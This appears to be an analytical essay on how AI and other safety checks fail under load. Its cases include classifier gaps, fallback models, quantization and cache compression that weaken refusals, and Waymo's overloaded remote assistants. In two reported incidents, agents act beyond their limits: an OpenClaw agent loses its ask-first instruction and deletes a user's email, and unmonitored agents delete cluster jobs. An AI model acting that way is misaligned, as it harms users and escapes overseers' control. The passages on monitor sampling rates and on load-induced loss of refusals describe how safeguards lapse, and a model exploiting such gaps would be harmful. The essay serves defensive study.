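Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows why engineers often prefer to fail open. Requests to Google's cloud services pass through Service Control, which checks policies and quotas. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new quota check two weeks earlier. They released it region by region, but its faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy was present, so the gradual release never triggered it. On 12 June somebody added a policy with blank fields, and it spread around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed everywhere, and customers' requests failed although the services behind it were healthy.

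Load did not start this failure either. Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make each one fail open, so that requests can continue when one check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, since skipping them for an hour would probably, at worst, let some customers use more than they paid for. But the same component also checks whether requests are authorised, and skipping that check could expose customers' data, so a single rule for the whole component would be a mistake. Cloudflare drew a similar lesson from its outages. It announced in December 2025 that if a configuration file is corrupt, its software should use a known good version or pass traffic without a score. It expected to let customers choose whether some services fail open or closed.

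A rough calculation helps to compare the options for an AI service. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the average harm if one gets through, and *B* the average cost of blocking a legitimate one. For a request without a verdict, failing open costs *hH* on average and failing closed costs (1 − *h*)*B*. Failing closed is better when

*H*/*B* > (1 − *h*)/*h*.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, blocking unchecked requests is justified only if a harmful answer is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request. Usable help with a biological weapon clearly meets that threshold, but an insult in a chat probably doesn't. The harmful share *h* may also rise during an overload, because attackers learn that the check is failing or caused the overload themselves, and a higher *h* lowers the threshold for blocking.

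*B* can be large too. Microsoft's filter covers self-harm, and a person in distress who gets an error message may not try again. If hospital staff rely on an assistant for treatment guidance, blocking every answer during an emergency could delay care. Overload also tends to happen when many people need a service at once, so a blocked request may do more harm on average then than on a quiet day. Because blocked users often retry, failing closed can also prolong the overload.

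These drawbacks are a reason to choose the rule separately for each kind of harm and action. A service might let ordinary conversation continue without being checked for rude language, but hold back an answer about dangerous pathogens. It would then need a way to tell the two apart when the main classifier is unavailable. This is easier for agents, since a gateway doesn't need a language model to recognise a command that deletes files.

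A system that blocks an action when its safety check times out can do more than return an error. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a design in which one component estimates how safe a proposed action is and how uncertain that estimate is, and a separate layer decides what to do. When the uncertainty is too high, this layer blocks or halts the action and sends the case for priority audit. In the paper's hospital example, an assistant that drafts messages to patients must then say that it doesn't know, or pass the question to a clinician. A designer could treat a check that times out the same way. Under load, though, many checks time out together, so clinicians would receive the most cases at the busiest time.

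### Eleven months without a check

A skipped check can go unnoticed for a long time. The longest well-documented case comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, though load did not cause it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

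The cause was a flag intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. Traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", in the report's words. Anthropic had to use the stored transcripts to find out what had happened.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people sent during the period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to elicit harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. One reason, as summarised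 in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks.

A monthly count of flags for each platform could have revealed the gap sooner. The review found 1,197 high-risk transcripts in eleven months, or about 110 a month. The production classifiers might have flagged a different number, but probably not zero, so a count of zero would have looked suspicious. An alarm triggered by a drop in the count would not have helped, because the classifiers had never run on this traffic and the count had always been zero.

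Anthropic's previous risk report, in February 2026, did not consider these platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right concern and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic.

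Monitoring after the fact may not fill such gaps. According to rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors examine all internal traffic from some kinds of agent work but as little as 0.2% or 0.02% from others. A monitor that randomly samples 0.2% of exchanges would have an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100 harmful ones. In another incident from the same risk report, unmonitored agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster, and staff learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared.

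With both the flag and an overloaded check that fails open, answers arrive normally and no alarm sounds, but the flag is easier to find with a test. One known harmful request, sent through the feedback platform on a quiet day, would have shown that nothing blocked it. A check that fails open only when overloaded would block the same request on a quiet day, so an operator has to send such requests regularly, including during the busiest minutes, to find the gap.

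## Fallback modes that were never tested for safety

When a gateway skips a safety check, the answer still comes from the model its developers evaluated, but heavy load can also change the model. According to *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026), systems commonly respond to congestion by sending requests to a smaller model, reducing the amount of reasoning or shortening the text the model takes into account. The user then gets an answer from a combination of model, settings and input that a pilot on idle servers may never have used.

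### Another model

Many applications reach AI models through a gateway that connects to several providers. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes how gateways such as LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter send a request to one provider and, if that provider fails, resend it to another. The first provider may have timed out, returned a server error or rejected the request because the customer had sent too many, and heavy traffic can cause any of these failures. The user gets an ordinary answer with a success code, and the response may not indicate that a different model wrote it.

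A fallback model from another provider has had different training, so it refuses different requests, and the safety checks around it also differ. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model, but Anthropic released only Fable 5 for general use because it has much stronger safeguards. A safety evaluation therefore applies to a model together with its safeguards, and switching providers replaces both.

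The application's own code may fail too. An application written for Azure might look for the error object that marks an unscreened answer. If another provider's responses lack that object, the code would treat every answer as screened. If the safety check is itself a language model, its substitute may miss more attacks, like the faster of the two models that Uber's engineers compared.

A smaller model may not relieve the overload. Sanabria points out that users who get a poor answer often ask again, so a weaker model can use more capacity per completed task. Suppose it needs 60% of the usual computing time per attempt but satisfies only half the users each time. The average task then takes two attempts and 120% of the usual time. This result is theoretical and depends on how often people retry.

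Some fallbacks are part of the safety design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one for requests to Fable 5 that a classifier blocks because they might help someone attack computer systems. The service tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so the fallback also lets many legitimate users still get an answer.

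This fallback is much easier to evaluate than one triggered by load. Anthropic knows in advance which model will take over and what kind of request it will receive. The switch also happens even when traffic is low, so a small pilot would trigger it. But when a gateway changes providers because of an overload, it sends requests of every kind to whichever model is available.

### Lower precision at busy times

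A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learned in training. Developers usually evaluate a model with 16 bits per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits, known as quantization, saves memory and can speed up computation, but slightly changes the model. Operators have usually chosen one precision and kept it, but researchers have now built servers that change precision as load changes.

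*NestedFP* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) stores a model so that a server can run it at either 16 or 8 bits. It is meant for surges that are too short for an operator to add machines. In a record of Azure traffic from May 2024, the rate ranged from 31 to 98 requests a second within a single minute. On a scaled-down minute of this traffic, a 16-bit model was too slow for 19 seconds and an 8-bit model for 8 seconds. The switching server did as well as the 8-bit model while running at 16 bits 68% of the time. During the other 32%, users would have received answers from the 8-bit version.

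The change can also come in the middle of an answer. MorphServe, a server described in *Efficient and Workload-Aware LLM Serving via Runtime Layer Swapping* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025), replaces some of the model's layers with 4-bit copies when memory runs short or requests wait too long, for example more than 100 milliseconds. A swap takes about 6 milliseconds, and the model continues its answer from the same point. The full model may therefore start an answer that a partly quantized model finishes.

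*NestMSQ* (Kurz, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest of these systems, in which precision depends directly on concurrency. The system varies the precision of a model's intermediate results as well as its weights. It generates text with 16-bit intermediate results only if at most 32 requests are generating at once and it has no new prompt to read in the same step. With eight requests in progress on a set of mathematics problems, it generated 98 to 99% of its tokens this way. At higher loads that share fell, and accuracy fell almost in proportion. Accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher with 16-bit intermediate results throughout than with 4-bit.

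All three are research prototypes. They show that a system can adjust precision according to load, but they aren't evidence that large providers do this. The benchmarks described here measure accuracy, output quality and speed, which can't substitute for testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that substitution on 51 combinations of model and precision. In ten of them, text quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. An operator who screened new versions by quality alone could have approved all ten.

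A second group of studies concerns the key-value cache, the model server's working memory. The cache fills up as more requests run at once, so an operator may start to compress it only when traffic grows. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) stored the cache at lower precision in eleven models and counted how many refusals turned into compliance.

| Source | What ran at lower precision | Model | Effect |
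|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | Weights, 4 bits (GPTQ method) | Llama 3.2 1B | Refusals fell by 68 points |
| Kadadekar | Weights, 4 bits (AWQ method) | Llama 3.2 3B | Refusals fell by 23 points |
| Kaya | Weights, 4 bits (simple rounding) | Llama 3.2 3B | Compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 10 points |
| Kaya | Weights, 4 bits (simple rounding) | Qwen3 4B | No significant change |
| Xu and colleagues | Cache, 8 bits | Qwen 2.5 7B | 30% of refusals became compliance |
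| Xu and colleagues | Cache, 4 bits | Mistral 7B | 15% of refusals became compliance |
| Xu and colleagues | Cache, 3 bits | Gemma 2 9B | 0.8% of refusals became compliance |

The table also includes results from *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). For Llama 3.2 3B, Kaya and Kadadekar found changes in opposite directions, using different quantization methods and prompts. The drop in compliance that Kaya found was not a clear gain in safety, because the quantized model also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

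Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size had the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, moved the results up or down by a few points, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the effect. The change in refusals therefore depends on the exact errors that a quantization method makes in a particular model. Developers cannot predict it from the number of bits, so they have to compare each quantized version with the original.

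Such comparisons need care because small disturbances change individual answers even when the overall rate stays the same. When Kaya forced models to begin with a few words of a compliant reply, 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, in both directions, with no clear change in the overall rate. Xu and colleagues count only changes from refusal to compliance, which could make ordinary noise look like damage. But their simulated 8-bit cache turned only 0.2% of Qwen's refusals into compliance, so noise cannot explain the 30% that changed under a real 8-bit setting in vLLM, a widely used model server. That setting keeps fewer significant digits than the simulation. Another 8-bit format in vLLM changed 7%.

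The evidence is most worrying for servers that drop to 4 bits. It is fairly reassuring for 8-bit weights, which changed refusals by less than 3 points in the four models Kadadekar tested with them. However, most of the models in these studies are small, and none of the refusal tests used a server that changes precision with load. MorphServe first replaces the layers that seem to matter least to the model's overall output, and this ranking might miss layers that are important for refusals. In the Qwen model, Xu and colleagues found that compressing the cache of a single layer to 3 bits removed 69% of refusals.

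Testing the low-precision mode takes little compute. Xu and colleagues' method takes about 35 minutes on one graphics processor to identify which parts of a model's cache to protect. In their tests, protecting those parts recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

### Instructions that drop out of the context

Operators can save even more memory by deleting parts of the cache. The model then continues without some of what it has read. The lost text can include safety rules, which companies often put in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before every conversation).

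*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) tested five deletion methods on two models. Each system prompt contained a task instruction and a rule not to reveal the instructions. When the rule came first, the models kept following the task instruction even with most of the cache deleted, but they increasingly revealed the instructions when asked. A test that checked only whether the models did the task would have found little wrong.

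The methods had deleted far more of the rule than of the task instruction. When the researchers put the task instruction first, the methods deleted more of its entries and the models followed it less well. A developer could therefore weaken a safety rule just by moving it within the prompt, and would notice only with compression on. The researchers reduced the problem by protecting chosen words from deletion and by deleting a similar share of each instruction.

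The researchers chose the amount of compression, so the experiment does not show how much a busy service would use. Its results are still a reason to test each safety instruction separately, at the highest compression the service can reach.

An agent can lose an instruction in a similar way with only one user. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, reported that this had happened with her OpenClaw agent, a program that can act on a user's accounts. She had told it to ask before it did anything to her email, which had worked on a small test inbox. On her full inbox, the agent had to condense its earlier text to make room, lost the instruction and began deleting messages.

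The size of the inbox caused this failure. No other users were competing for the agent's resources, so a test with one user and a full-size inbox could have revealed it. Under load, a service that shortens the context to save memory could produce the same loss with a much smaller inbox.

### Conversations cut off by a switch

Switching providers can lose the whole conversation if the new provider receives only the latest message. Pandey and Singh measured this with 150 artificial conversations. In each, the user mentions a fact at the start, such as a code name, then talks about other things and finally asks about the fact. The test then simulates a failure of the first provider, OpenAI, and a gateway sends the question to an Anthropic model. They ran all 150 conversations five times, with 100 in progress at once, for a total of 750 switches.

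When the gateway forwarded the full history, the second model recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases (99.2%). In the other six, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date. When the gateway forwarded only the last message, the second model never recalled the fact.

The baseline's zero follows from the design, because the model was never sent the code name it was asked to recall. The paper calls this baseline the industry standard, but it also says LiteLLM and Portkey resend the same request to the next provider. Applications normally include the whole conversation in each request, so the history would usually survive with those gateways. Pandey and Singh work for Metriqual, which sells a gateway, so they have an interest in making the usual approach look weak. Their result is most relevant to services that keep the history on one provider's servers and send only new messages.

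The 99.2% figure is more informative, but it is less precise than a result from 750 independent trials would be, because it comes from 150 conversations repeated five times. It also depended on the gateway keeping conversations separate, which an early version failed to do when many ran at once.

The baseline forwards a single user message, so it would drop the system prompt along with the history. For safety, losing the rules in the system prompt may matter more than losing facts the user mentioned. An assistant told never to discuss medication doses, or an agent required to confirm every payment, would continue without those instructions. Pandey and Singh tested only recall of facts, but their method would also work for rules. A tester could put a prohibition in the system prompt, force a switch and ask the second model to break it.

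### How a rare mode can dominate the risk

Operators might accept an untested fallback because the service seldom uses it. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much worse the fallback is. Suppose a service has several modes. Mode *i* is active for a share *tᵢ* of the time, receives *qᵢ* requests a second while active and fails on a share *rᵢ* of them. The overall failure rate is the average over the modes, weighted by time and traffic:

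*R* = Σ *tᵢqᵢrᵢ* / Σ *tᵢqᵢ*

Suppose the normal mode fails once in 100,000 requests and the fallback once in 1,000. The fallback is active 2% of the time, always during peaks, when traffic is twice as heavy as usual.

| Mode | Share of time | Share of requests | Failure rate | Failures per 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98% | 96.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 96 |
| Fallback | 2% | 3.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 392 |

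The fallback causes 80% of the failures. An estimate based on a pilot that never entered the fallback would be 100 failures per 10 million requests, about a fifth of the true number.

In this example, the fallback causes more than half of all failures once its failure rate is about 25 times the normal rate. The refusal studies suggest that such a ratio is possible. If a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests lost 30% of those refusals, as Qwen did with an 8-bit cache, it would comply with about 31% of harmful requests instead of 1%. Most changes in precision do much less damage, but an operator cannot know how much a particular change does without testing it.

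Forcing the service into its fallback mode tests it with far fewer requests than waiting for the fallback to occur naturally. By the rule of three, showing that the fallback fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes 3,000 requests in that mode without a failure. When the fallback handles 3.9% of traffic, a tester who waits needs about 77,000 requests in total to collect those 3,000, and a pilot without load peaks would never collect them.

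### Fewer modes, each tested

Forcing a system into every fallback mode becomes impractical when there are many of them. If ten services each choose independently among four levels of reduced quality, they can produce 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. *HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers dealt with this problem in the Bing search engine.

Each of Bing's services used to protect itself from overload separately. In one incident, a new feature increased calls to a shared model server. The feature had passed a test on a fraction of the traffic, where there was enough capacity. After full release, a surge of less than ten minutes pushed the server over its limit in one data centre. The server reduced its quality and stayed available, but the services that depended on it kept sending calls, and errors spread. The share of repeated searches that gave identical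 results fell from its usual level of about 90% to 63% and took more than four hours to recover.

HiLO, the system that Microsoft then built, allows six states for web search, from full quality to the most reduced. Each state sets the level of every participating service. Engineers first try a new state on test traffic or copies of real requests, then on 0.5%, 1% and 5% of users. They also raise traffic to about twice the normal peak to check whether the states save enough capacity. In January 2026 Bing went through nine surges, the largest 2.4 times the normal peak, and the relevance of its results never fell by more than 0.43 points, compared with 1.11 points in the earlier incident.

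The same approach could work for safety, but Microsoft's published results don't show whether it does. Its engineers approved the states on measures such as relevance, user engagement and revenue. An AI company could add refusal rates and safety-check coverage, and with only six states, it could run the full set of safety tests on each.

The service can still leave the tested states. If a Bing service is under more load than HiLO predicted, it can reduce its quality further than the current state prescribes, and if HiLO itself fails, each service goes back to setting its own quality level. Both rules help keep the search engine running, but they can bring back untested combinations during the worst overloads. To prevent this, designers would have to make the system refuse requests that the tested states cannot handle.

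### A backup that was too small

A fallback also needs enough capacity for the traffic it takes over, as a failure of Britain's emergency telephone service showed. BT, a telecommunications company, answers 999 and 112 calls and connects them to the emergency services. Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) reports that nearly 14,000 call attempts by 12,392 people failed on 25 June 2023.

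At 6:24 a.m. an error in a configuration file began to disrupt the main system. Call handlers' computers restarted as soon as a call came in, and some calls dropped out during transfer. BT's staff could not find the cause, so they decided to switch to the backup. Their first attempt, at 7:33, failed because they did not know the procedure well and the instructions were poor, and the partial failure became total. The second attempt succeeded at 8:50, but the backup had trouble handling demand, and the disruption lasted until 4:56 p.m.

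Load made the last and longest phase of this failure worse, although a surge of calls did not start it. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that the backup had too little capacity and too few functions for demand that BT could reasonably have expected. Deaf and speech-impaired people who relied on BT's text relay service could not make calls at all. In its *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023), Ofcom also criticised the lack of clearly defined and tested procedures. A full-scale rehearsal could have exposed both the poor instructions and the shortage of capacity.

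AI services can run into the same shortage. Pandey and Singh gave up on one backup provider because its free tier accepted only 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations needed it at once, their retries kept it overloaded.

Even a backup with slightly less capacity can break a safety property. Suppose the output check from the earlier examples, which handles 100 answers a second, has a backup that handles 90. At 80 answers a second, the main check misses the 200-millisecond limit for 1.8% of answers and the backup for 13.5%. If the gateway fails open, more than seven times as many answers go out unscreened with the backup, although both checks judge content equally well. A rehearsal at 50 answers a second would hardly reveal the difference, because the backup would miss the limit for only 0.03% of answers.

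## Human reviewers who receive too many requests at once

When software cannot settle a case, the last fallback is often a person. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per case can settle 120 an hour, and a company can't double its trained staff within minutes, as it sometimes can with servers. Human review is therefore a queue handled by a few reviewers who are slow compared with software. The best-documented overload of such a queue happened at the robotaxi company Waymo in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

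### A cautious rule at dark traffic lights

That Saturday a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car may also occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The assistant doesn't steer the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that assistants do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific questions, and the car's software can reject their answers.

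In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi rides, Waymo (2026) said that a car waits until an assistant replies, "which usually happens promptly". This rule fails closed, but waiting carries its own risk because a car stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance.

Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and the cars handled them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to human reviewers began to far exceed their usual volume. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections until they received a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and directed the cars to park or return to their depots. Its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software mostly worked in the situation it was designed for.

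Waymo says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment, and that the rule had worked in smaller outages. Those outages showed that cars sent sensible requests and got usable answers, but were too small to show what would happen when hundreds of cars sent requests at once.

### What the city recorded

The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA filed on 13 February on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments. It combines the city's records with figures that Waymo had disclosed two weeks earlier. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that the company had withheld such figures at a CPUC conference in January, calling them trade secrets.

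Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stoppages, which the CPUC defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo says that some had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour, and that nobody can tell whether a car really needed help without reviewing each stop.

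More than 96% of the stoppages ended when the car drove on by itself. That figure includes both two-minute and hour-long waits, and Waymo did not publish the durations. Staff had to fetch the remaining cars, up to 64 by the city's estimate. Some of those had parked out of the way of traffic.

The blackout also overloaded the Waymo staff who answer its hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

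A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m., and staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to ask the company to move the car, then again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. Another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes five messages that the mayor sent Waymo over three hours. He texted the first at 5:46, about a blocked fire engine.

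The blackout also increased demand for emergency services. The city's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department 58% more. The cars therefore needed the most help at the same time as their standing still did the most harm. SFMTA cautions that it cannot use its records to separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the blackout itself. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that staff were too busy to record many more.

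The hotline had already failed once, during an emergency that did not involve a citywide blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

### A model with 800 cars

A simple model shows how such a backlog forms. Its numbers are invented, because Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes. Suppose 800 cars are driving through a blackout, and each requests confirmation after every five minutes of driving. Forty operators take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute.

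If nobody had to queue, each car would complete a cycle of driving and asking every five and a half minutes, and the 800 cars would send about 145 requests a minute. The operators can't keep up, so cars wait. A waiting car sends no new requests, which slows the arrivals until they match the operators' capacity. With *N* cars, a capacity of *C* answers a minute, a driving time of *Z* minutes and an average time of *R* minutes from request to answer, the balance is

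*N*/(*Z* + *R*) = *C*, so *R* = *N*/*C* − *Z*.

Here *R* is 800/80 − 5, or five minutes. By Little's law, if 80 requests arrive each minute and each takes five minutes, about 400 cars are stopped at any moment.

The operators can keep only 400 cars moving, however many are on the road. With 400 cars, the average wait for a free operator would be only a few seconds, but with 1,200, 800 would stand still and each would wait ten minutes. Long waits start at around 440 cars, so a company could test half its fleet in a real blackout and conclude that it had enough operators.

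The jam also forms quickly. When *S* cars are standing, the others stop at a rate of (800 − *S*)/5 a minute, and the operators release 80 a minute. If traffic is flowing freely at the start, *S* = 400(1 − e^(−*t*/5)) after *t* minutes, so about 250 cars are standing after five minutes and about 350 after ten. A manager who notices the jam after a quarter of an hour and then calls in extra staff is too late to prevent it.

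The model overestimates the overload in San Francisco. It predicts 4,800 waits of about five minutes in one hour, whereas Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppages in eleven hours. The real overload must have been milder or shorter, probably because the cars sent requests at only some dark traffic signals and because the 829 cars were not all in the area at once.

### Thin staffing and requests that arrive together

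Suppose the same company had first run a pilot with 20 cars and four operators. In the same blackout, the cars would send fewer than four requests a minute to operators who can together answer eight. The average wait for a free operator would be about one second, and the pilot would pass.

The pilot differs from the full service in both size and number of cars per operator, and the table separates these two differences. Each car sends a help request after every 50 minutes of driving on the ordinary day and after every five minutes in the blackout.

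| Cars | Operators | Cars per operator | Time to an answer, ordinary day | Time to an answer, blackout | Cars standing still, blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 30 seconds | 31 seconds | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 37 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 |
| 800 | 160 | 5 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 73 |
| 800 | 40 | 20 | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 400 |

The delay depends on the number of cars per operator, not on fleet size alone. A fleet of 800 cars with 160 operators copes with the blackout, while a pilot of 20 cars with one operator has the same five-minute delay as the thinly staffed large fleet. A small pilot could therefore have exposed the problem if the company had staffed it as thinly as it planned to staff the full service. Companies usually staff pilots generously, for good reasons, and this hides the problem.

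Thin staffing does no harm on an ordinary day either. The 800 cars then keep about eight of the 40 operators busy on average, and that number almost never rises above 20 by chance. A manager who saw months of such data could reasonably conclude that 40 operators are too many. As long as the cars run into trouble independently, a large fleet needs fewer operators per car than a small one, because when one car needs help, most of the others usually don't.

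In a blackout, the cars' requests for help are no longer independent. Every car in the area encounters dark traffic signals in the same hour, and requests rise about ninefold. Neither the thin staffing nor the simultaneous requests alone would have caused long waits.

Waymo has fewer assistants per vehicle than the model assumes. In February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. Not all the vehicles are on the road at once, and the shared worldwide team can turn to San Francisco when other cities are quiet. Whether the ratio is safe depends just as much on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that Waymo and six other developers of driverless vehicles all refused to disclose how often their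 assistants intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how close the assistants are to their limit.

### More operators or fewer questions

In the model, the company would need at least 73 operators to keep up with requests during the blackout, almost twice the 40 it has. It could instead have each car send a request after 15 minutes of driving rather than five. The fleet would then send about 52 requests a minute, which the existing operators could answer without a queue.

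Waymo has mainly taken the second route. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context at dark signals and reduces the number of requests. An automatic alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Marking the region prevents much of the correlated demand, but only during blackouts. A flood or an earthquake would cause many cars to send other kinds of requests at the same time.

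When cars ask fewer questions, people also check fewer of their decisions. If assistants rarely corrected a car at a dark signal, the confirmations added little safety and mostly caused delay. But if corrections were common, cars that now proceed more decisively will make some of the mistakes that people used to catch. The missing figures on assistance would help to establish how often assistants made corrections.

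Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout did not seem to reveal a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had not done so because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Its managers also apologised for the communication failures.

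Koopman's criticism fits the timeline, since Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests, much longer than a jam takes to form in the model. But an earlier suspension might not have cleared the streets immediately. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the service had stopped taking passengers, and cars on their way to a depot still had to cross dark intersections.

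How much disruption an overloaded reviewer causes depends on where the system stops as well as how long it waits. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve its classification as a vehicle that can reach a safe state without human help. A car that could pull over before asking a reviewer would wait just as long but block far fewer people.

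Smith also suspects that handling the queue poorly can make delays worse than understaffing alone would. Some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If an operator answers a car that is stuck behind another, the answer is wasted, and the car may have to ask again. In the model, if a quarter of the answers went to cars that couldn't move, useful capacity would fall from 80 to 60 a minute. Average delay would rise from five minutes to more than eight, and 500 cars would stand still instead of 400. Answering the car at the front of each jam first would avoid this loss. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo told the hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems, but declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

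### New rules and a second mass stall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, adopted new rules in April 2026. It began drafting them in 2024, so they are not simply a response to the blackout. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

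Since 1 July 2026, companies must also staff their emergency hotlines well enough to answer within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This rule addresses the 53-minute call, and companies can meet it only by staffing for the busiest hours. It covers calls from emergency services but not requests from the cars. The overview describes training and licensing rules for remote assistants but mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for one.

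The new reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane, and whether several of their cars did so at once, but a car counts as immobilised only if somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. This would exclude the 96% of December's stoppages that ended when the car drove on, which are the kind a backlog of confirmations would produce. The CPUC's two-minute measure includes them, but Waymo treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential.

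Waymo's cars stalled in large numbers again three days after the hotline rule took effect, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded in the traffic afterwards and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Heavy traffic caused the stalls, and there is no public evidence that remote assistants had a backlog. The failures were still correlated because many cars met the same obstacle at the same place and time.

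The mayor then wrote to the state asking for new standards and for proof that these systems can handle large-scale incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). His letter also cites reports that the manual override, which lets emergency workers move a car themselves, did not work as designed that night. The override is their fallback when nobody at the company answers. The city had already asked the CPUC for emergency plans and exercises scaled to fleet size, and later in July a member of Congress proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

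Koopman and Missy Cummings, who studies automated vehicles at George Mason University, argue in Reuters' *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) that companies should need a further permit once their fleets pass a certain size, and should have to show that they can handle large-scale failures. The queueing model supports a new test when a fleet grows, but the threshold should also depend on the number of operators, because halving the staff creates the same risk as doubling the fleet.

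On 11 November 2026 the DMV restricted Waymo again, this time barring its driverless cars from freeways, mainly because several had driven into an active construction closure. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars have had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. That is substantial evidence about how a car drives, but weak evidence about how many cars can get help at once, because assistants had time to spare during nearly all of those miles.

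### Approving the actions of AI agents

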